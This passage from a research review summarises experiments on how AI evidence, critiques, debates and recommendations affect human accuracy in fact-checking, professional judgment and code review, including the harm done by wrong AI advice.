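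When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people alone, so this help did no detectable harm. Of the nine kinds of help the team tested, only this one significantly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023), which is modest evidence given the number of tests.

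A critique is a claim that something is wrong, so it is closer to a verdict with reasons than to plain evidence. Attaching a quotation from the source might therefore make it safer. Saunders and colleagues found that adding quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but did not change the number of flaws they found. They did not report whether quotations helped labelers reject invalid critiques.

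In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, and evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone (*p* = 0.004). As in customer support, help that suited beginners did little for more skilled people or made them do worse.

Showing both sides of a question has had mixed results. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, help from a model that was right 75% of the time raised 192 people's accuracy on difficult questions from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's own accuracy. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Jain and colleagues also found no benefit from two opposing arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), however, people's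 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they followed a debate, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help.

Bad advice can do a lot of harm. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that when the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in an art task and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. These figures cover only the cases with bad advice, so they don't show whether the AI helped on balance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court cases, reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct recommendations were larger than the losses from wrong ones.

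Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

Critiques can also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs containing planted problems. Some started from a ChatGPT review that covered 42% of the problems on average. They kept most of its comments but found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers working alone, and saved no time. They reported more problems in total, mostly less serious ones, and concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned.

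A critic is more useful if it finds problems that people miss, and there is some sign that ChatGPT does. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' suggestions, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. If developers stop searching after reading ChatGPT's list, though, they will miss some problems they would have found themselves. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have finished their own, although the study did not test that order.
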